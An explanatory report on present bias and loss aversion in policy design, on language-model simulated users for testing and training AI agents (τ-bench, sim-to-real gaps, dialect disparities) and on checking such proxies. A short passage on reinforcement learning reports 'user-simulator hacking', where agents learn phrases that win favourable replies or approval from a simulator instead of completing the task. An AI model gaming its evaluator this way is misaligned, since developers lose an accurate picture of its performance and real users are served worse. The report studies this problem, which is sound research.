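A tax of (1 − b) × H, paid at the till, makes the two conditions the same. A consistent planner has b = 1 and needs no tax. The meta-analysis of present bias described earlier put b at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. If H is set at $20 for illustration, these values give taxes of $1.24 and $5. A designer who took b from experiments with money could therefore set the tax at about a quarter of the right level. Gruber and Koszegi's model is more complicated because smoking is addictive, so each pack also increases the desire for later ones.

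The calculation also shows who loses when the model is wrong. Suppose a pack costs $6 before tax. A present-biased smoker with b = 0.75 who gets $23 of pleasure from it will buy it, because the price and the discounted harm total $21. Judged by this smoker's long-run aims, the full cost is $26, so buying the pack is a $3 mistake, which a $5 tax prevents. A consistent smoker who gets $28 of pleasure from the pack gains $2 by buying it, but the same tax stops that purchase too.

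There is good evidence that many smokers belong to the first group. In *The New Economics of Smoking*, Gruber reports that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. One study he cites found that over 80 percent try in a typical year, and that 54 percent of serious attempts fail within a week. Repeated failed attempts are stronger evidence than a stated desire to quit, which people might express to a researcher because it's the expected answer. In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, Gruber and Koszegi (2002) conclude that the evidence fits inconsistent smokers at least as well as consistent ones.

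Modelling smokers accurately isn't enough to choose the right policy either. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* adds a manufacturer with a monopoly. Present bias and passive smoking lead to too much smoking, but the monopoly reduces consumption. Whether the government should tax or subsidise cigarettes depends on which effect is larger.

### Trying a public policy on simulated people

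Simulated populations would let a government or company test a rule before applying it to real people. Recent studies vary widely in how much they reveal about people, because only some compare their simulations with human data.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (March 2026) uses no human data. It simulates seven two-player games between prospect-theory agents, which stand in for people, and AI agents that maximise their average reward. The prospect-theory agents use textbook settings, including a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. Some know the payoffs from the start and others have to learn them.

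Neither side had a clear overall advantage. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, the learning human agents often played far from the theoretical optimum without losing much reward. They did worse in Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to go to the same event but each prefers a different one. Against learning opponents, they often gave in and went to the opponent's preferred event, but about 10 percent of the time they still went to their own alone and earned nothing.

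Human agents who knew the payoffs did well against learners in this game because they never gave way. When two of them met, each went to their own preferred event and both got nothing. This seems to come from how inflexibly they chose rather than from loss aversion, so it would be a mistake to read the results as a forecast of how biased people will fare against AI. The paper says it doesn't aim to predict behaviour. The rule for setting the reference point also changed some outcomes. In a game about trust, learning human agents and AI agents cooperated under two of the rules and played safe under another.

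*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares its agents with people. It studies rules for assigning applicants to places, such as students to schools. Under one such rule, deferred acceptance, students apply to their favourite school first, and each school provisionally holds the best applicant it has seen. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school can still drop the student it holds for a better one. Applying to a favourite first never reduces a student's chance of a place elsewhere, so students have no reason to misstate their preferences.

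An alternative, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, cancels applications that block other students without helping the student who made them. This can give students better places, but students can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. In theory, people should therefore be more honest under the original rule. Hoshino and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the instructions from an earlier experiment with people, then compared the models' results with those of the human participants for the same sets of preferences.

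| Rule | People who reported their true preferences | Language-model agents that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | about 70% | 87% |

The agents were more honest than people under both rules, but it matters more that they reversed which rule produced more honesty. An education authority that chose the rule with the more honest simulated students would pick deferred acceptance, but real participants were less honest under that rule than under the other. Some agents named the rule or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither, so they may have been drawing on what economists have written about it.

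Hoshino and colleagues were mainly interested in markets where language models act for people, and the agents' behaviour suits that use. Under deferred acceptance, at least 86 percent of trials in every set-up ended in a stable match, meaning that no applicant and institution would both have preferred each other to what they got. When randomly paired agents negotiated freely instead, the figure was never above 60 percent. The study therefore supports using these agents to act for applicants but counts against using them to predict what applicants would do.

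*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison between models and people. It turned 15 published human studies into 30 tests and ran them on 12 models. The tests covered attitudes, behaviour, and relationships such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 50 and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.

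The scores for behaviour are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues divide how often the agents do something in one condition by how often they do it in another. They order the conditions so that the ratio for people is above 1. If changing the condition has no effect on the agents, their ratio is 1, which still scores 50, and the average behaviour score with the simplest personas was 56. When the agents' ratio is above 1, the score rises with it until it reaches 100, however small the effect was in people. A model that greatly exaggerates a human bias can therefore score higher than one that gets its size right.

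Small changes in the set-up could also reverse a prediction. In one of the original studies, people revealed more on a casual-looking web page than on a professional one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this result and scored 76 when its personas listed only facts such as age and income. When the personas were written for the scenario, its simulated users trusted the professional page and distrusted the casual one, and the score fell to 1. A company relying on the second version would wrongly expect a casual design to make its users more guarded.

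### A mistake to correct or a preference to respect

Even a designer who could perfectly forecast how people would respond to a tax or a message wouldn't know from that alone whether to use either one. Taxing smokers for the harm they do to themselves makes sense only if their impatience is a mistake. If their impatience reflects what they want, the tax makes them poorer or leads them to give up something they value.

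The best argument for calling it a mistake relies on the smokers' own judgment, since most of them want to quit, try to, and fail within days. A tax that helps them quit replaces their choice to smoke with their choice to stop, and doesn't require the government to judge whether smoking is good. Gruber also notes that low-income smokers cut back most when prices rise, by about 10 percent for each 10 percent increase. If they want to quit, the tax may therefore help them most, even though it seems to fall hardest on them.

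Opponents reply that the person who wants a cigarette now is as real as the one who will regret it later, and that nobody has shown why a government should side with the second. A reply to Gruber in Regulation (2002) argues that policymakers, who tend not to smoke, often assume that any decision to smoke is a mistake. Another critic, published by the Cato Institute, agrees with his future self that he shouldn't smoke, but wants to make that choice freely rather than because of a tax. A tax also falls on people who don't want to quit, and on elderly smokers who may have little left to gain from it.

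Much of this disagreement is about whether people can carry out the choices they make freely. A voluntary commitment, such as a deposit that a smoker loses by buying cigarettes, seems to satisfy both sides. Beth, the sophisticated planner who took a detour to avoid the doughnut shop, would sign up for one, but Alice wouldn't because she doesn't expect to give in. Since the critics' answer works for people who foresee their own weakness, the case for a tax is strongest for those who don't.

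Suppose an agent manages someone's money and can accept 100 bets, each with an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. A person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 would refuse each bet on its own, because they weigh a $10 loss as heavily as a $20 gain. An agent that copied this preference bet by bet would refuse all 100. Together, the bets gain $250 on average and have less than a 2 percent chance of losing money. The person would almost certainly accept them as a package, which is a strong reason to treat the separate refusals as a mistake.

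The opposing argument is that losses hurt. If the agent reports every result as it happens, the person will experience about 50 wins and 50 losses, for a felt total of 50 × 15 − 50 × 20 = −250. Someone who knows they react this way may sensibly prefer to avoid the bets. But the agent could report only the yearly total, which would remove the main reason for refusing them. In this case, how to respect the person's preference depends on how often they want to hear from the agent.

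An agent that books user A's physical therapy has to decide whether to treat A's γ of 0.6 as a preference or a mistake. If it treats the γ as a preference, it will book nothing while A is three stages from recovery, and A will never get better. If it treats the γ as a mistake and plans with 0.9, it will book the sessions. A loses 2.7 points if the agent books nothing and A's real aims match the higher value, but only 0.5 points if it books the sessions and A's real aims match the lower one. The agent would therefore have reason to book the sessions even if it thought the two possibilities equally likely, as long as A could cancel. With smaller stakes or a harsher treatment, booking nothing could be the better choice.

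An agent may follow neither the person's impulses nor their long-run aims. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, describe shopping through a language model as a principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a decision to an agent that has different information and perhaps different goals. The model has to infer what the user wants from prompts, past behaviour and demographic details. Reusens and colleagues also cite evidence that language models discount the future more steeply than people do and respond more strongly to nudges. An agent with these tendencies could buy something that the user would have refused both in the moment and on reflection.

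## Testing AI systems with simulated users

Before a company lets an AI agent handle refunds or bookings, it needs to know how the agent copes with customers. Paying people to play customers for every new version is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a language model play them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, in which the simulated customer cost only about 23 cents per retail task. The saving is worthwhile only if an agent that does well with simulated customers also does well with real ones.

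### One customer-service task, step by step

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. The test runs as follows:

1. The simulator, originally GPT-4, receives an instruction that the agent can't see. It contains Mei's name, postcode and requests. If she can do only one thing, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.
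2. The simulator opens the conversation. The agent has the shop's policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders. It asks Mei to identify herself and finds her order.
3. The agent works out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and gives her both figures.
4. The simulated Mei chooses the return and confirms it.
5. The agent uses the return tool, which changes the order's status in the shop's database.
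6. The simulator ends the conversation. A program compares the database with the correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts.

The score is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

score = database correct × required information given

The conversation can take any course, but the agent fails the task if it fails either check. Because the simulator words its messages differently each time, repeating a task also shows how consistent the agent is. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models in the original study, passed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of passing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25 percent.

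Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one correct outcome. This lets a program mark the results, but it also fixes in advance most of the choices that could reveal a bias. If Mei decided at the last moment to keep the bottle, because she already owned it and giving it up felt like a loss, the database would no longer match the expected version, and the agent would fail the test even though it did what she asked.

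### What changed when people played the customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three participants did each task separately, chatting with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and then rating it. Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

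To compare the models with people, they built the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores cover how customers talk. They combine many small measurements, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase, and each measurement gets a score of

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Identical figures would give a score of 100.

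The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and measured the gap between the two rates in each band. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. An error of 12 points gives a score of 88. The sixth score is calculated in much the same way for the ratings, using the average difference between the simulator's answers and people's.

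| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One group of people against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (length, politeness) | 45.1 | 26.4 | 87.4 |
| Information (how much detail, how early) | 86.6 | 71.2 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (doubt, questions, objections) | 74.5 | 50.8 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors (anger, changes of approach) | 87.6 | 48.9 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
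| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 72.7 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **60.3** | **92.7** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was well below the 92.7 between groups of people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 72.1.

The index can mislead a developer who cares about only one of its parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing was very unlike a person's, but the model matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another. It would therefore be a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1 for estimating how often this agent succeeds, though a poor one for studying how customers talk.

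The simulators' messages were longer, more polite and more complete than people's. Of the messages people sent, 29 percent had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the participant typed only those and needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

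Simulators also responded to mistakes more gently than people did. When the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation, a participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and asked for help finding the right one. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6 percent of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3 percent, while UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, expressed it in only 3.0 percent.

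Customers who explain everything and forgive mistakes make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one. It did worse with the four models trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, so a low success rate isn't evidence that a simulator is realistic.

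The simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of whether the agent seemed human, on a question with three possible answers, were higher than people's by 55 percent of the scale. Its overall ratings were too high by 18 percent of the scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's automatic check disagreed with people too. Participants considered 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33 percent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither verdict is always right. A customer may leave happy without noticing that the agent changed the wrong order, and the check may reject a reasonable solution that its designers didn't foresee.

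Asking the simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human figure of 11. But expressions of doubt rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human figure of 6, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

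The human data in the comparison also has weaknesses. The participants were acting, with no money or holiday at stake, so real customers may get angrier. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly. This removes people who weren't trying, but it may also remove some of the carelessness that an agent would meet in practice.

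Newer simulators seem to make the test even easier. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the time when each of three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6 percent with people. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 percent with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers.

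### Customers from four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost in Simulation* whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and had each person do four shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o.

The first experiment ran the same agent on all 115 shop tasks with four different simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A developer who switched simulators between testing two versions of an agent could therefore report a gain of almost nine percentage points even if the agent had not improved.

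For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50 percent. The table gives results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group tested in every country.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
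|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulator was least accurate for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Differences in the agent's success rate between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between speakers of Standard American English and AAVE was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with Standard American English speakers and 39.4 percent with AAVE speakers. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. The analysis accounted for education and experience with AI, but all the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black,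 so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

For American participants as a whole, the simulator underestimated the agent's success rate on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks that the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people. On tasks that it passed three times out of five with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent of people.

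The way the researchers chose the tasks may explain part of the first gap. If the agent failed a task five times out of five with the simulator, it can't do worse with people, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. An agent with a 20 percent chance of passing a task has a 33 percent chance of failing it five times in a row. Luck is a less likely explanation for the second gap. The agent passed 67.8 percent of all shop tasks with the same simulator, so on tasks it passed three times out of five, it should, if anything, do slightly better on another try. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

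### Why one study found inflation and the other found errors both ways

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators usually make an agent look better, while Seshadri and colleagues found that they can also make it look worse. On average, though, the simulator in Seshadri and colleagues' study also made the agent look better. The agent's success rate was 50 percent with simulated customers and 45.2 percent with American participants. Zhou and colleagues reported an overall success rate, in which a simulator's errors on hard and easy tasks can cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues deliberately included many hard tasks and reported each difficulty level separately.

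With GPT-4o as the simulator, Zhou and colleagues also measured a smaller calibration error, 9.6 points against 15.1 for Seshadri and colleagues' American participants. The studies used different agents, tasks and people, so some difference is unsurprising. Zhou and colleagues also estimated each task's difficulty from all their simulators, and chance affects that estimate less than one based on five runs with a single simulator. Two groups of people in Zhou and colleagues' study differed by 8.1 points, so most of the 9.6 points may be ordinary variation between people. Seshadri and colleagues give no comparable figure for their participants.

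Because of this disagreement, a developer can't correct simulated success rates by subtracting the same amount, such as ten percentage points, from each one. The corrected rates would be too low for some tasks and customers and too high for others.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. The agent alone caused 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5 percent of those with people. The customer alone caused 40.0 percent with simulated customers and 62.2 percent with people, who misunderstood or carried out only part of the instruction. A developer who studied only the failures with simulated customers would spend time correcting the agent's mistakes, even though helping confused customers might prevent more failures.

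### Differences of manner and missing biases

Most of the faults these studies found in simulated users are conversational habits, such as politeness, long messages and giving all the details at once, rather than cognitive biases. These habits still matter, because if no simulated customer is vague, the test can't show whether the agent asks good questions. The lack of frustration is an emotional difference, and overly kind ratings are a bias in the simulator's own judgment.

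Human misunderstandings are closer to bias, because a customer who has misread the policy acts on a false belief. Overconfidence might also show in how customers express certainty, but Zhou and colleagues counted words such as "definitely" without checking whether the customer was right. Neither study measured loss aversion, overconfidence or myopia. Language models choose between gambles more rationally than people do, and simulated customers could well be too rational in the same way. A test like τ-bench would rarely reveal this, because the instruction usually fixes what the customer wants.

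A simulated user without present bias can hide a difference between two agents. Suppose a shop offers a customer a $60 refund in a week or $50 of store credit today, and the customer spends so much there that credit is as good as cash. A present-biased customer who multiplies the value of anything in the future by 0.8 values the refund at $48 and takes the credit. One agent just lists both options, while another also points out the $10 difference and offers a reminder when the refund arrives. An unbiased simulated customer takes the $60 from either agent, so both get the same score. Only a present-biased one could show whether the second agent's extra help works. The designer would also have to decide whether taking the $50 counts as a failure, which depends on whether the customer's impatience is a mistake or a preference.

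Tests of this kind are rare. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) notes that only a few studies have explored whether simulated people can reproduce human irrationality, and argues that they should do so in conversation as well as in isolated answers. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, also called MIMESIS, to show 13 difficult behaviours found in real conversations, such as keeping some requirements hidden, gradually changing the goal and refusing to clarify. These behaviours make a customer harder to serve, but they aren't errors in weighing gains, losses or probabilities.

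Newer test designs leave more room for simulated users to hold false beliefs. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench with 114 telecom tasks in which both the customer and the agent can use tools, as happens in technical support. A designer could write a customer who is certain they have restarted the phone when they haven't, and see whether the agent checks.

### Training beside the wrong partner

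Developers also use human proxies as partners when training an agent, and assuming that people act optimally has long caused problems there. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, the 2019 study using the cooking game Overcooked, explains why this assumption is safer in competition than in cooperation. In its competitive example, an agent that expects a perfect opponent plans for 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, an agent that expects a perfect partner aims for 8 points and gets only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

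The researchers trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. These agents did very well with their copies and much worse with people. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only one of the two pots. They waited beside it for their human partner to deliver the soup, while the partner was filling the other pot. In another kitchen, they kept going round in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way.

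Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained with a model that imitated recorded players. The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent in five kitchens. Agents trained with the model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around an inflexible partner and the model couldn't.

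An imperfect human model could also do harm. In one test, an agent planned its moves by predicting exactly what its partner would do next. It worked well when it had the partner's true behaviour, but got stuck in loops when it relied on an imitation of the partner trained on different recordings.

Imitating people requires recordings of them, which may not exist for a new task. In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead used general knowledge about human biases. They created a pool of biased artificial partners and trained one agent to work as well as possible with all of them. A co-author's project page, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives confirmation bias, anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information) and loss aversion as examples of these biases. In the cooking game Overcooked, this agent did better than agents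 trained with partners that had no such biases.

This is encouraging, but a varied pool may help even if its members don't make the mistakes people make. The 2019 study discusses a similar possible explanation for its own results, that an erratic partner exposes the agent to more situations. To show that the human biases themselves help, researchers would need an agent trained with partners that have those biases to outperform one trained with equally varied partners that make mistakes people don't make.

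Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, use cumulative prospect theory, which includes loss aversion, to model partners whose attitude to risk the agent doesn't know in advance. They argue that the assumption of a rational partner is most likely to fail in situations that prompt risky decisions. The cooking game Overcooked offers few of these when each soup earns a fixed reward, so it may be a poor test of how loss aversion affects teamwork.

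### How an agent learns to suit its simulator

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. If the reward comes from conversations with a simulator, training favours whatever works on the simulator. A small advantage in training can then become a large loss in use, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an agent can either act on a customer's first message immediately or check the details first. Acting immediately succeeds 95 percent of the time if the message is complete and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Checking first succeeds 85 percent of the time either way.

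| | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| First message is complete | 90% | 40% |
| Success if the agent acts at once | 87.5% | 50% |
| Success if the agent checks first | 85% | 85% |

Training on simulated customers teaches the agent to act immediately. Its success rate with simulated customers rises by 2.5 points, while its success rate with people falls by 35. The developer would see only the improvement in the training record, and testing the finished agent with the same simulator wouldn't reveal the drop.

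An agent can also learn to influence the simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that a simulator that agrees with the agent's mistakes rewards it for winning approval instead of completing the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a related problem, "user-simulator hacking", in which the agent finds phrases that get extra hints or more favourable replies from a particular language model. In the LOGIGEN experiment, an agent trained with a simulator whose wording hardly varied earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one trained with a more varied simulator. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting to the simulator, and found that varying the simulator's behaviour reduced the problem.

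In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on real people. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on messages real users had sent to chatbots. Other language models scored each conversation, and the scores were used as the reward.

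The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher scores from that simulator, but the 283 people who compared assistants preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6 percent of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained version 58.1 percent of the time, and to the one trained with role-play 57.3 percent of the time.

Suh and colleagues also compared assistants on a benchmark of real requests, with language models as judges. Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personalities produced better assistants, but not as good as those from the simulator trained on human messages. Using a larger model for role-play made no clear difference, while enlarging the simulator trained on human messages did help. That simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, where the user's reactions shape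 the result, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. The benchmark may somewhat overstate this advantage because its requests come from the same collection of conversations as the simulator's training data, so the study with participants is better evidence.

Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern with MIMESIS. Across eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, whichever of nine other simulators played the user in the test. This shows the agents had not just adapted to the simulator they were trained with. But all nine test users were also language models, and may share habits that people lack.

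A simulator with the wrong amount of bias would distort training in the same way. Suppose a developer trains an AI careers adviser on simulated people who almost always prefer their current job, when many real people would be willing to move. The adviser would almost never earn a reward for suggesting a move, so it would learn to stop.

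## Checking and correcting a proxy before relying on it

The developer of the careers adviser could have caught the problem before training by giving the same job choices to a few hundred real people. Some checks can rule out a bad proxy without new human data. But in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) use such checks only to stop a project, never to approve one, because a proxy can pass them all and still be wrong about people. A designer can work through the five steps below in order.

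### 1. Test it on new people and new settings

Before fitting a proxy, the designer should set aside some people and some whole settings for testing, such as a different price or a new exercise programme. Success with new people shows only that the proxy works in the settings it was fitted to. In Asano and colleagues' tests, Centaur gave people's choices an average probability of 52 percent on its own benchmark, while two ordinary Qwen3 models gave them 51 percent. On new tasks about risk and delay, Centaur's average fell to 34 percent, below the ordinary models' 36 percent.

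A language model may have seen the results of a classic experiment in its training text, so the experiment may not be a new setting for it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared language models with people, only one of which used new scenarios. One remedy the paper describes is to list every version of the setting that matters, such as all combinations of price and delay, and compare the model with people on a random sample of them. The average error on that sample is a fair estimate of the average error over the whole list, even if the model has memorised some versions.

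The test should also include interventions that don't affect people, because a designer who tests only those that do would miss effects that appear in the model but not in people. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects from 156 studies, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none.

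High overall accuracy can hide a serious error if a proxy's mistakes are concentrated in one condition. Suppose half of customers accept an offer at each of two prices. A proxy predicts every choice correctly at the old price and 80 percent of choices correctly at the new one, where all its mistakes are false acceptances. Its average accuracy across the two prices is 90 percent, but it wrongly predicts that the new price will raise acceptance from 50 to 70 percent.

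This step can't reveal how the proxy will do in a setting unlike any tested, and it can't confirm an inferred reward function.

### 2. Rerun the decision under rival biases

Suppose a designer wants to know whether users will accept a bet with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $10. A loss-averse user accepts if their loss-aversion coefficient is below 4. Most published estimates lie between about 0.9 and 3.8, and users anywhere in that range would accept, so the designer needn't measure loss aversion. With the $15 prize from the earlier example, the threshold is 1.5, which falls inside that range, so loss aversion would be worth measuring.

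The rival models should also differ in the type of bias, which usually matters more than its exact strength. For example, an underconfident user who puts the chance of winning the $40 at one in three will accept only if their coefficient is below 2. In the physical therapy example, halving the effort of a session helped under either bias.

A language model has no bias setting to vary, so Tigre and Souto put the same questions to several models and compare how they rank groups of customers. They advise abandoning the simulation if the rank correlation between any two models is below 0.5, and go on to collect human data if all the correlations are above 0.8. Agreement is weak evidence because language models learn from similar text and can share faults, as the overly polite simulated customers did. Rerunning the decision with each model therefore shows whether it depends on the choice of model,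 but can't expose an error they all share.

### 3. Fit the noise level and examine the fit

Many designers leave the noise setting β at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether estimating β improves reward inference. The researchers gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five responses for each, and chose the β that made those responses most probable. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses.

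The simulated people had systematic biases, so the noisy-rational model was wrong for them at any β. Fitting β still reduced the loss from acting on the inferred rewards when the people were myopic, but when they were optimistic, it did no better than leaving β at 1. Knowing the exact bias often worked much better than either fitting β or leaving it at 1.

Myopia can look like noise because a low discount factor shrinks the values a person compares. Suppose one action leads to 10 points in three steps and the other is worth nothing. A person with a γ of 0.5 values the first action at 1.25, while an observer who assumes a γ of 0.9 values it at 7.29. If the person's β is 1, the observer can match their behaviour by setting β to about 0.17. The same β works if the reward doubles, but a more distant reward would need a lower β. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, the best β for a myopic person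 changed little from one reward function to another, so the fitted β was still useful in the real task.

How much optimism changes behaviour depends on the odds and the rewards. Suppose a patient with a β of 1 is one stage from recovery and follows the earlier optimism rule with ω = 0.1. If recovery is worth 10 points and a session has a 0.6 chance of success, an observer who assumes accurate beliefs needs a β of 1.4 to match the patient's behaviour. With a 0.3 chance, the observer needs a β of 2.2. If recovery is worth only 3 points and the chance is 0.3, a session is worth −0.1, but the patient values it at +0.1. No β fits this behaviour, because the patient favours the worse action. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β varied more between reward functions for optimists, and that at the most extreme settings no reward function fitted the behaviour well.

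A designer should be suspicious of a noisy-rational model if its fitted β is close to 0 or changes a lot between tasks, or if people often do things the model rates as very unlikely. A good fit doesn't prove that the inferred rewards are right. For people with a γ of 0.1, the model fitted well and β was stable, but almost every reward function explained the behaviour equally well.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. If an action is worth 2 points less than the best one, the model makes it 14 percent as likely as the best one at β = 1, but only 0.2 percent as likely at β = 3. At the higher value, seeing a person pick that action by mistake just once can lead the observer to almost rule out the person's true reward function.

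They also tried the method with seven people. Fitting β helped when participants had to demonstrate a route with slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly. The noise level thus depends on the task as well as the person. Calibration also requires people to pursue goals that someone else has set, and an app can't set how much a patient wants a healthy shoulder.

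### 4. Keep several behavioural models

A designer who can't tell which bias a person has can keep several models, give each a weight and update the weights with Bayes' rule after each choice the person makes, as in the example of Alice's walk towards the café. If one model is right, its weight will approach 1, unless another model predicts the same behaviour, as with users A and B.

If none of the models on the list is right, the weights can be badly misleading. Suppose a patient exercises on half of all days, and the only two models predict 30 percent and 75 percent. They start with equal weight. After 100 days with 50 sessions, the first model has 99.7 percent of the weight, even though its prediction is 20 percentage points too low. With 56 sessions, the second model would have 99.8 percent.

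*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes how Bayesian model weights can strongly favour one model, then just as strongly favour another when the data change slightly. A weight near 1 may mean only that a model is "less useless than the rest", as *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) puts it, so the designer should also check how well the leading model predicts.

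*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes an alternative called stacking, which weights the models so that their combination best predicts choices that were not used to fit them. For this patient, stacking would give about 56 percent of the weight to the first model and 44 percent to the second, for a combined prediction of 50 percent. This is a better forecast, but the weights no longer indicate which bias the patient has. The method comes from general statistics, and this work does not test its advantage for models of human bias.

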